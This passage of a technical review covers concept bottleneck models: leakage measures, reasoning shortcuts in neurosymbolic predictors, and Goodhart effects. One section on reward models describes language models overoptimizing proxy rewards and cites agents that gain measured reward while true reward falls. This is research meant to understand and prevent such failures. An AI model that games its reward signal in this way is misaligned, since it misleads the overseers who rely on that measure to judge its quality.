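The method first builds a tree from the true concepts, so leakage cannot affect it. In some final groups, no question about the true concepts can separate the cases any further. For each of these groups, the method then allows questions about the soft scores of the concepts that led to it, such as whether the "long" score is above 0.7. All the cases in the group have the same true values for these concepts, so any improvement must come from extra information in the scores.

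The amount of leakage is the reduction in uncertainty. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of 6s and 8s, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the digit. If a question about a soft score splits the group into two equal parts, one 90% 6s and the other 90% 8s, then 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the leakage is 0.53 bits.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo applied this to handwritten 6s, 8s and 9s, with concepts for length, thickness and width. Under sequential training, soft scores could further divide 3 of the tree's 15 groups. The largest leak was in a group where the "long" score leaked 0.23 bits and raised accuracy from 45% to 58%. Under joint training, soft scores could further divide 6 groups, and in that same group the leak was 0.97 bits and accuracy rose to 81%. This fits the earlier finding that sequential training leaves some useful information in the scores, while joint training adds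 much more.

In the bird data, the method found that a model had distinguished red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones by the exact value of its "solid breast pattern" score. The available concepts could not separate the two species, but the score was below 0.7 for red-bellied woodpeckers and usually higher for red-headed ones. Someone who sees this could accept the distinction or add a concept that separates the species properly. Total leakage also fell as Ragkousis and Parbhoo added more bird concepts. The method is less practical for very large datasets because the complete tree becomes hard to read.

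### Models that use a vector for each concept

Concept embedding models give leakage much more room. For each concept, the network computes a probability ĉ and two vectors from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". The label predictor receives the mixture

ĉ × v⁺ + (1 − ĉ) × v⁻

The concept loss applies only to ĉ, so the vectors can carry other information about the image. When Parisini and colleagues compared such models, final accuracy was higher when the vectors held more information about the answer, but it had no clear relationship with concept accuracy. They also cite earlier work in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts barely affected final accuracy.

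Raising λ made the probabilities cleaner but also made each vector carry more information about other concepts. Someone who checked only the probabilities would therefore conclude that leakage was falling, when it was growing in the part of the model that produces the answer.

For concept embedding models, good performance under intervention is not evidence that leakage is low. When a user sets "striped" to 1, the label predictor receives v⁺, which the network still computes from the whole image. Training often includes simulated corrections, which reward the network for putting information about the answer into whichever vector a correct intervention would select. Parisini and colleagues call this pattern alignment leakage and found it in two of five datasets. A model with alignment leakage can respond very well to corrections because the selected vector already contains the answer.

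### Does the score depend on the right part of the image?

A concept score might also depend on the wrong part of the picture, for example if "tail colour" depends on the bird's head. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this on synthetic pictures with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent, so knowing one didn't help predict another. They then searched for changes outside a concept's own position that would move its score as far as possible.

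All the networks had perfect concept accuracy, yet these changes moved the scores by at least 0.4 on average, out of a maximum of 1. For networks with seven layers, the average was above 0.9. Depth mattered more than the number of weights. Longer training also made the problem worse, and networks trained long enough to reach perfect concept accuracy were among the most affected.

However, this search allowed changes of any size, including ones that would never occur in a real picture. When Raman and colleagues instead blacked out an unrelated shape, the seven-layer network's scores moved by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.50 for the relevant shape, so on ordinary pictures the network relied mainly on the right part of the picture.

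The bird results are more worrying because covering an unrelated body part changed a concept score almost as much (0.107 on average) as covering the relevant part (0.113). The network could still predict the tail's colour when the tail was hidden, apparently by using the head or body. Training on more varied combinations of concepts reduced a related problem, in which images with the same concept label received very different scores.

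A concept score may depend on irrelevant parts of the image even without training on the final task. Margeloiu and colleagues found that a "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird under both joint and independent training, though they warned that their method for locating the important pixels might be unreliable. This dependence doesn't always cause leakage. If all birds of a species share the same labels, a concept head can infer the tail label from the bird's face and output exactly 0 or 1, with no extra information. A score that depends only on the tail could still leak, because the tail's shape may also reveal the species.

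### What the measures miss

Each measure covers only part of the problem:

| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | Extra information about the answer in one score | Information irrelevant to the answer, or a score that swaps its concept for something equally informative |
| ICL | Extra information that two scores share | Information that appears in only one score |
| Conditional form | Information about the answer that no true concept provides | One score carrying another listed concept |
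| Accuracy after interventions | Harm from replacing scores with true values | Leakage in vectors that remain after the correction |
| Covering parts of the image | Dependence on the wrong place | Extra information from the right place |

A model can also have a low leakage score because it ignores its concepts, so a low score does not mean that the concepts explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based variant. The variant predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concept scores, so storing extra information in those scores would not improve its answers.

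The most serious omission is labeling error. In practice, all these formulas use the labels as the "true concepts", so a human simulator that reproduces every label exactly has no leakage by any of the information measures, even if the labelers missed many tumours.

A direct translator can even score worse on leakage than a simulator. In the hospital example, labelers found 160 of the 200 tumours in 1,000 scans. Suppose the final answer is whether the patient turns out to have cancer, which is true of exactly the 200 patients with tumours. That answer has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and the labels remove 0.49 of them. A direct translator that detects all 200 tumours removes all 0.72 bits, so its CTL is 0.32, while the simulator's is zero. An engineer who chose the model with less leakage would therefore choose the simulator, which misses 40 tumours.

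## Can a concept be wrong while every final answer is right?

A concept score can carry exactly as much information as it should and still be wrong if training has attached the concept's name to something else. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut when the wrong meanings still yield correct final answers. They have studied it mostly in neurosymbolic predictors, where a neural concept head feeds its outputs into fixed, human-written logical rules instead of a label predictor. Engineers usually train these models on final answers alone, because concept labels are expensive and the rules seem to determine what each concept means.

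### Right answers from wrong concepts

Suppose the rule is "answer yes if exactly one of A and B is present". A concept head could report every present concept as absent and every absent concept as present. It would turn "only A" into "only B" and "both" into "neither". Every final answer would still be right, even though every concept would be wrong. More data wouldn't help, because the flipped head gives the right answer for all four combinations of A and B.

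In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) describe a more dangerous case, in which a self-driving car has the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Since both concepts lead to the same action, the car can drive perfectly with a "red light" score that responds to pedestrians. If someone asks why it stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation will refer to a red light that isn't there. If engineers then reused the concept head in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when pedestrians are in the road.

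All the leakage measures in the previous section would be zero for this failure, because the flipped score for A carries one bit about A, just as the true value does. Replacing every score with its true value would not reveal the problem, because the rule also gives the right answer for the true values. Correcting only one score can make a right final answer wrong. Suppose the car's head has swapped its two concepts, and a pedestrian is crossing at a green light. The head outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the car stops. If a user notices that the light isn't red and corrects only that score, the car won't stop for the pedestrian.

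### When final answers determine the concepts

Concepts are identifiable from final answers if, given unlimited data, only the correct concept head fits those answers perfectly. Whether this holds depends largely on the rule that maps concepts to answers. If two combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, a sufficiently flexible head can output one in place of the other without increasing the task loss.

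Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, show how to count the possibilities. They assume that each input has one true combination of concepts, that each combination has one correct answer, and that the training data covers every combination. If n(y) combinations lead to answer y, the head can report any of those n(y) in place of each one. The number of mappings that get every answer right is therefore

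n(y₁)^n(y₁) × n(y₂)^n(y₂) × …

with one factor for each possible answer. One of these mappings is correct and the rest are shortcuts.

In the "exactly one" task, two combinations lead to "yes" (only A, only B) and two lead to "no" (both, neither). This gives 2² × 2² = 16 mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts. Further restrictions on the head reduce the number:

| Restriction | Mappings that get every answer right | Shortcuts |
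|---|---|---|
| None | 2² × 2² = 16 | 15 |
| Different combinations must get different outputs | 2! × 2! = 4 | 3 |
| Concept labels for one "yes" and one "no" combination | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 |
| Both of these | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| The head scores A and B from separate parts of the input | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, only the flip survives. A single labeled example of A would then rule it out as well.

The count rises quickly as more combinations share an answer. In the driving rule, three of the four combinations lead to "stop", so there are 3³ × 1 = 27 mappings. If the answer depends on whether an odd number of three concepts are present, there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings. A rule that gives each combination its own answer, such as "twice A plus B", allows no shortcuts.

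Gaps in the training data allow more shortcuts. Suppose a model learns to read handwritten digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training set forces it to read all four digits correctly.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If a rule treats A and B alike, a head can swap them. If no rule connects two groups of concepts, a head can swap concepts within each group independently.

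These counts cover only heads that commit to one combination for each input. A head could also split its probability between the correct combination and the flipped one. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* that removing all the committed shortcuts also removes the mixed ones, as long as splitting probability between combinations that lead to different answers never makes the model more confident in an answer. This condition holds for rules based on probability and for some versions of fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth.

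### Why accurate answers put no limit on concept errors

A theorem by Yang and colleagues (2024), which Marconato and colleagues review in their survey, shows that a head can have a task loss of zero and an unlimited concept loss. This is possible if the head can learn any mapping and the training answers leave, on average, more than one combination of concepts possible.

In the "exactly one" task, each answer rules out two of the four combinations, but identifying the true one requires ruling out three. The flipped head gives the true combination a probability of zero, so its cross-entropy concept loss is infinite. High accuracy on the final task therefore can't guarantee any level of concept accuracy. However, the theorem proves only that such a head exists, and training may not find it.

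A guarantee is possible when the same head scores each part of the input separately. Wang and colleagues (2023) considered inputs whose k parts all have the same concept value. If different values always lead to different answers for these inputs, a low task error guarantees a low concept error. Adding two binary digits meets this condition, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums. The "exactly one" task doesn't, because "neither" and "both" lead to the same answer.

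The guarantee is weak even when it applies. The bound on the concept error shrinks only as fast as the k-th root of the task error. For two digits (k = 2), a task error of 1 in 10,000 guarantees only that the concept error is at most on the order of 1 in 100.

### What trained models do

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) tested how often training finds shortcuts. The researchers combined a network with rules in three ways and trained each version until they had 30 models with nearly perfect answers. On the three-concept odd-or-even task, all 90 models had learned a shortcut, although the data covered every combination. On sums of two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% had. When the researchers made the head process each concept separately, the rate fell to zero on both tasks. The zero rate on the odd-or-even task may depend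 on the number of concepts, since a head that flips every concept changes the answer when there are three but not when there are two.

Bortolotti and colleagues scored both answers and concepts with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Their models processed each digit or object separately and had no concept labels. One model received the correct rules, while the other, a concept bottleneck model, had to learn its label predictor.

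| Task | Rules given: answers / concepts | Rules learned: answers / concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Whether the sum is odd or even | 0.99 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.09 |
| Class of a scene with simple objects | 0.99 / 0.25 | 0.99 / 0.19 |

With separate processing, the sum task has no shortcuts, and both models learned the digits. The other two tasks have many shortcuts, and neither model learned the concepts. On the odd-or-even task, some of the models that learned their rules used only two of the ten digit values, which is all the task requires. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions.

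Separate processing also fails when the data has gaps. In another 2023 experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained models on 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The digits in each pair were both even or both odd, so a model could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every sum right. With no other remedy, the three methods had F1 scores (out of 100) of 85 to 99 for the sums and at most 0.3 for the digits.

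The same researchers used real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. A model trained only on the actions had an F1 score of 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. The model's action predictions were far from perfect, so ordinary errors probably explain some of the concept mistakes. But the gain from concept labels shows that the network could have learned the concepts much better than it did. The remaining errors were partly due to the labels, which often marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent when they were present.

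### What each remedy costs and guarantees

Concept labels address the problem most directly, but the number needed can be very large. If the head can treat every combination of concepts differently, labels for some combinations don't constrain how it treats the others. Ruling out every shortcut then requires labels for every combination that shares its answer with another, and each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations. If the head processes concepts separately, far fewer labels are needed, because a label for one digit applies wherever that digit appears.

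Another option is to train the same concepts on several tasks, so that a shortcut survives only if it gives the right answers on all of them. In the 2023 experiments, models that learned only to add digits from three pairs had concept F1 scores of about 0. Models that learned only to multiply them scored between 38 and 78, and models that learned both scored above 98. The choice of examples still matters. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues say that adding the products 20 and 6 to the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 removes every shortcut. But a head could still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, because neither the sum nor the product depends on the order.

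Reconstruction requires a second network to rebuild the input from the concepts and separate values for details such as handwriting style. This stops the head from merging different digits into one, but not from swapping them. In the odd-or-even task with three concepts, perfect reconstruction would reduce the 65,536 mappings to 4! × 4! = 576. Reconstruction is also hard with real photographs, in which a pedestrian occupies a small part of a complicated scene.

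Using prototypes requires less labeling. Prototypes are labeled examples that serve as reference points for each concept, and the head assigns a concept according to how close an input is to each one. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes versions that need only one labeled example per concept. According to the survey, prototypes can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full concept labels do, as long as the inputs for each concept form a separate cluster inside the network. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) instead change how the network connects to the rules. Tying each network output to exactly one logical statement significantly reduced shortcuts in their tests on handwritten digits.

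Ensembles can reveal shortcuts, though they don't remove them. BEARS trains several concept heads to give the right answers while rewarding them for disagreeing about the concepts. In the driving example, one head might report pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse. Averaging their outputs then gives uncertain predictions for pedestrians and red lights but confident ones for green lights, which no shortcut affects. Engineers can use this uncertainty to decide which concepts to label. Five to ten heads are usually enough. But agreement between heads doesn't prove that a concept is right, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

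A single ordinary head usually can't express this uncertainty. Suppose only A is present in the "exactly one" task. To represent the ambiguity, the head would need to give 50% probability to "only A" and 50% to "only B". But most heads score each concept independently, so giving A and B 50% each also gives 25% to "both" and 25% to "neither", which lead to the wrong answer. Training therefore pushes the head towards certainty in one reading. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a single model that fills in the concepts over several steps, so that each new value can depend on the earlier ones. According to the survey, the model's uncertainty estimates are at least as good as those from BEARS.

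| Remedy | Main cost | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Labels for many combinations | No shortcuts if the labels are correct and cover every combination |
| Several tasks | Answers for every task | No shortcut that fails any of the tasks |
| Reconstruction | A second network, which is hard to train on real scenes | No merging of different combinations, but swaps remain |
| Separate processing | A way to isolate each object | Fewer possible mappings, but swaps may remain |
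| Prototypes | At least one labeled example per concept | As few shortcuts as full labels, if the concepts form separate clusters |
| Ensembles | Training 5 to 10 heads | No removal of shortcuts, only a warning when heads disagree |

Combining remedies can work much better than using one. In the experiment with 16 pairs of digits, partial concept labels alone left the concept F1 score near zero for two of the three methods. Adding a penalty for using some digits much more often than others raised those scores to 88.0 and 98.6. The third method reached only 41.5. No remedy tested on the driving data has removed every shortcut.

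### When the model also learns its rules

A concept bottleneck model learns its label predictor, the rule that maps concepts to labels, so that rule can be wrong as well as the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut. They don't count renaming alone as a failure. If a model trained without concept labels uses "7" for every 3 and its label predictor treats "7" as 3, someone can recover the intended meanings by matching the concept outputs to a few labeled examples. This is impossible if the model gives 3 and 5 the same concept output.

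Learning the rule creates many more possible shortcuts. For a small version of the odd-or-even task, Bortolotti and colleagues estimated 63 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 111,000 with a learned one. But most of the additional shortcuts differ only in how the label predictor treats concept values that the head never outputs. Without these duplicates, about 127 remain. The largest version they counted had about 262,000 shortcuts with a fixed rule and 4.2 million distinct ones with a learned rule. Their theorem still applies. If no committed joint shortcuts exist, every model that fits the answers perfectly has the intended concepts and rule, up to renaming.

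New data can expose a joint shortcut. Bortolotti and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models to say whether the sum of two digits was odd, but left out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can fit this data by encoding even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracting the second value from the first. For the missing pairs, this gives −1, which isn't a valid answer. The researchers then varied the supervision, giving some models labels for all the digits and some models examples that taught the label predictor the right answer for the true digits.

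| Concept labels | Rule examples | F1 on familiar pairs | F1 on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Adding labels for two of the ten digits left concept accuracy at about 22%. Full concept labels taught the model what the digits meant but not the rule, because the training data didn't show how to treat the missing pairs. Even with both kinds of supervision, the label predictor scored only 0.69 on new pairs when given the true digits instead of the head's scores, so it hadn't fully learned the intended rule.

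Most concept bottleneck models are safer than these because they have a label for every concept in every training example. A flipped head would have a very high concept loss but the same task loss as the correct head, so even a small weight λ on the concept loss favours the correct one. Leakage is harder to prevent this way because it reduces the task loss. Shortcuts become a risk again when engineers leave some concepts unlabeled to save money, or when inputs contain combinations that weren't in the training data.

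## Why might stronger optimization make a concept score less truthful?

A concept score can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still be wrong about the few that a search selects for their high scores. Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law. Its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Charles Goodhart's original observation, made in 1975, was that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control.

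### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect, which it defines as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its measure to collapse.

Regressional Goodhart affects every inexact measure, because selecting high scores also selects errors that raise scores. If a hospital sends the ten scans with the highest "tumour present" scores for urgent review, noise will have raised some of those scores.

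Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization selects inputs so unusual that the usual relationship between the score and the concept no longer holds. For example, a "striped" score learned from photographs of animals might be highest for a computer-generated speckle pattern with no stripes.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A clinic that wants lower "bone spur" scores could take fainter X-rays, which wouldn't change the spurs. Joint training can have a similar effect, because the task loss can shift a "bone spur" score to help predict the arthritis grade without any change in the knee.

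Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different aims. If an email filter relies on a score named "asks for money", fraudsters can try different wordings until the score is low.

### The simplest case

Suppose a "narrow joint space" score S is the true amount of narrowing T plus an error E:

S = T + E

T and E are independent and follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curves, with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 0.25. A knee with T = 0 has average narrowing. The variance of S is 1.25, and T contributes 1 of that, so among knees with score s,

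average of T = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)) × s = 0.8s

A score of 2 therefore overstates the narrowing by 0.4 on average, and a score of 4 by 0.8. But knees that score 4 still tend to be narrower than knees that score 2, so choosing high scores helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Here, the clinic would multiply every score by 0.8.

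As selection gets stricter, the score becomes a poorer guide to differences among the selected knees. Its correlation with the truth is 0.89 across all knees, 0.53 among the top 1% and 0.35 among the top one in a million. The selected scores are so close together that errors explain most of the differences between them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that for independent normal distributions this correlation approaches zero, but extremely slowly.

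Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign, because the average truth keeps rising even as the correlation disappears. They also allow the normal errors to depend on the truth. If a and b are the variances of truth and error, a is larger than b, and c is their covariance, then the average truth above a high cutoff m is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

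With the variances used here, a covariance of 0.2 lowers the multiplier from 0.8 to 0.73, and a covariance of −0.2 raises it to 0.94. In the negative case, errors tend to be lower for narrower joints, so a knee needs more narrowing to reach the same score.

### Errors with heavy tails

Now suppose that one X-ray in 10,000 has a flaw, such as a bright marker lying across the joint, that adds at least 10 to the score. Flaws that add twice as much are eight times rarer. The correlation between score and truth across all X-rays falls only from 0.894 to 0.884, so a test on ordinary X-rays would barely reveal the problem. A clinic then looks for the narrowest joint by picking the knee with the highest score. On average, it gets these results:

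| Knees searched | Highest score without flaws | That knee's true narrowing | True narrowing of the chosen knee with rare flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

A set of 100,000 X-rays almost always includes a flawed image, which gets the highest score even though the knee in it is usually close to average.

These errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains why this matters. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. So if truth and error are both normally distributed, a very high total most likely combines a fairly high value of each. With heavy tails, a very high total is more likely to come from one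 enormous value than from two fairly large ones, and if errors have the heavier tail, that value is usually an error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when truth and error are independent, the effect of raising the score cutoff depends on how quickly extreme values of each become rare. If the error has a well-behaved heavy tail, and extreme truths become rare sufficiently faster than equally extreme errors, the average truth of the selected cases returns to the average for all cases as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail instead falls faster than every exponential, and the truth has no upper limit, the average truth of the selected cases grows without limit. Some readers objected to the word "catastrophic" because the first result is no worse than not selecting at all.

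El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the case where the true value always lies between 0 and 1. When errors are exponentially distributed, stricter selection raises the average true value of the selected items to a plateau. When errors follow a power law, like the flaws in the X-rays, the average rises and then falls back to where it started. They suggest that when errors have heavy tails, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the score and the true value. At a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This threshold can be very conservative. For the clinic, it is about half the knees, although picking one in 1,000 still works well.

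Converting an unbounded logit into a probability between 0 and 1 limits how much one very large score can raise an average reward, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic result. But the conversion doesn't change the ranking, so a clinic that picks the highest score would still choose the flawed X-ray.

### Errors that depend on the truth

Even light-tailed errors can undermine selection if they depend on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is normally distributed with variance 1. The score is exact for cases more than one standard deviation from the average and has a normal error with variance 4 for the rest. The errors average zero at every true value, but the highest scores come almost entirely from ordinary cases with large errors. As a result, the average true value of the selected cases never exceeds 1, however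 high the cutoff. If every case had this normal error, that average would grow without limit as the cutoff rose, so making the score exact for extreme cases makes selection worse.

Majka and El-Mhamdi classify the possible outcomes by what happens as the cutoff rises:

| Regime | Average truth of the selected cases | Correlation between score and truth among them |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Approaches its maximum | Stays positive |
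| Benign | Approaches its maximum | Approaches zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

In one example of the strong regime, the truth is never negative and averages 1, and the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest when the truth is smallest. Above a cutoff m, the average truth is approximately (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and a cutoff of 10, the average truth is about 0.01 if b = 3 and about 0.0001 if b = 5. A lighter tail lowers the average truth here because an error of a given size then implies a smaller truth.

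El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. The errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of truth, but their tail is heaviest where the truth is most negative. As selection becomes stricter, the average truth of the selected items falls without limit. We therefore can't tell whether strong selection is safe from the average size of a score's errors alone.

### Inputs unlike the training data

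Selection can fail even when the score has no random error. Suppose a program's true security rises with the number of input checks n, but each check also adds code that may contain bugs, so that

true security = n − 0.01n²

A "secure" score learned from programs with 0 to 10 checks might simply equal the number of checks. At 10 checks, the score is 10 and true security is 9, which is close enough for most purposes. But a search for the highest score will keep adding checks. True security peaks at 25 with 50 checks and falls back to zero by 100 checks, where the score is 100.

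More labels for ordinary programs would help only if they let the network detect the slight curve between 0 and 10. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation, which estimates between known points, and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, which estimates beyond them. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the relationship may change sharply outside the familiar range.

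### What happens to reward models

The best measurements of this kind come from reward models. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, so its output resembles a concept score named "good answer". Engineers then train a language model to produce answers with high scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as that pressure increases. Because human labels were too expensive, they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against the smaller models, either by picking the highest-scoring of n answers (best-of-n) or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large model.

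They measured the distance from the original language model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The large model's score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, as in the input-check example. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

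Independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because they never make quality fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, so a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues later examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails, which suggests that the decline comes from errors that depend on quality. But their search covered only a tiny share of possible texts, so it could have missed rare, enormous errors.

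Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the gap between the two scores. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this result comes from only two model sizes, and cites other work in which more capable agents often earned a higher measured reward but a lower true reward.

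In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much optimization a given number of labels can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the best quality they could reach. Across the number of comparisons M, this peak closely followed

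a + b√(log M)

The fit explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. √(log M) grows by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so each further improvement requires many more labels.

Their theory explains why. If σ is the spread in the quality of answers, K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, the average gain in quality is at most

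σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of labels, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers. Engineers should therefore let K grow only about as fast as that logarithm. The proof assumes that quality is normally distributed and independent across answers. The real scores were not exactly normal, but the formula still fitted them well. It also fitted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

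The problem persists with newer methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same rise and fall across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but with diminishing returns. Evaluators that reason more are not necessarily harder to exploit.

In both sets of experiments, the large model served as the labeler, so the curves show how far a score departs from the labeler's judgment as optimization pressure increases. They don't measure errors in that judgment, and more labels from the same source may not expose them. For example, if radiologists overlook certain tumours, more labels from the same radiologists would not reveal those tumours.

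### When networks change what words mean

Training can also change how one part of a system interprets another part's output. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) showed this in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* with two translation networks. One translated French captions into English, and the other translated that English into German. Both had already learned to translate from human examples. They were then trained together, with the French-to-English network rewarded only for the quality of the German translation. This is like jointly training a concept bottleneck model without a concept loss, where the English message takes the place of the concept scores.

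They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training on the new captions | English | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second network only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both networks, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for plausible English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with rewards for plausible English and for matching the picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

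Without a constraint, the English score fell by more than half while the German score rose. Researchers call this language drift. Most of the German improvement didn't require drift, since training the second network alone raised the score by about 6 points. Letting the English drift added only about 2 more, and the constrained networks did better still.

The reward for plausible English came from a language model trained on Wikipedia text. Using one trained on photo captions instead, together with the picture reward, raised the English score to 26.24, close to where it started. The picture reward checks whether a message fits the scene, while a language model can only check whether it looks like English. As Lee and colleagues point out, a fluent sentence about democracy would pass the language model's check even if the intended message was about elephants. Similarly, a penalty that only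 makes concept scores look typical would not ensure that they describe the input.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) found the same problem in networks that describe pictures to each other. A network rewarded only for success at the task produced ungrammatical messages unless the researchers also limited how far it could move from its original behaviour. A network that also kept training on human captions, which is similar to keeping a concept loss, made only occasional errors.

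Drift can also be invisible. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review, distinguishes structural, semantic and pragmatic drift. Structural drift damages grammar, semantic drift damages literal meaning, and pragmatic drift occurs when two networks adapt to each other until they interpret a message differently than a person would. Pragmatic drift is the closest to leakage, because a label predictor may use a concept score differently from the doctor who reads it.

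### When more pressure helps

Stricter selection helps as long as higher-scoring cases are, on average, closer to what the selector wants. In the X-ray example, this holds up to a score of about 5 but fails above 10, where almost every case is a flaw. Testing 10,000 random X-rays would find about one flaw. Checking the ten highest scores among 100,000 would find mostly flaws, so a clinic learns far more from checking the cases it is about to select.

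Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under heavy optimization, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems don't establish that default, because they show what follows from particular kinds of error but not which kinds are common. Gao and colleagues successfully predicted a decline, so forecasting is sometimes possible, but they could judge the selected answers with a model that defined the right answer. Maier and colleagues' warning applies most strongly where nobody can check the selected cases.

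Each training update can change the score's errors as well as the cases it favours, so a check made before training may not hold afterwards. How the errors change depends on the loss. More weight on the task loss tends to increase leakage, while more weight on the concept loss pushes the score towards its labels.

That second kind of pressure can make a score more truthful. If further training on accurate labels cuts the error variance in the simplest case from 0.25 to 0.05, the average true value at score s rises from 0.8s to 0.95s. For the knee a clinic picks from 1,000, true narrowing then averages 3.2 instead of 2.9.

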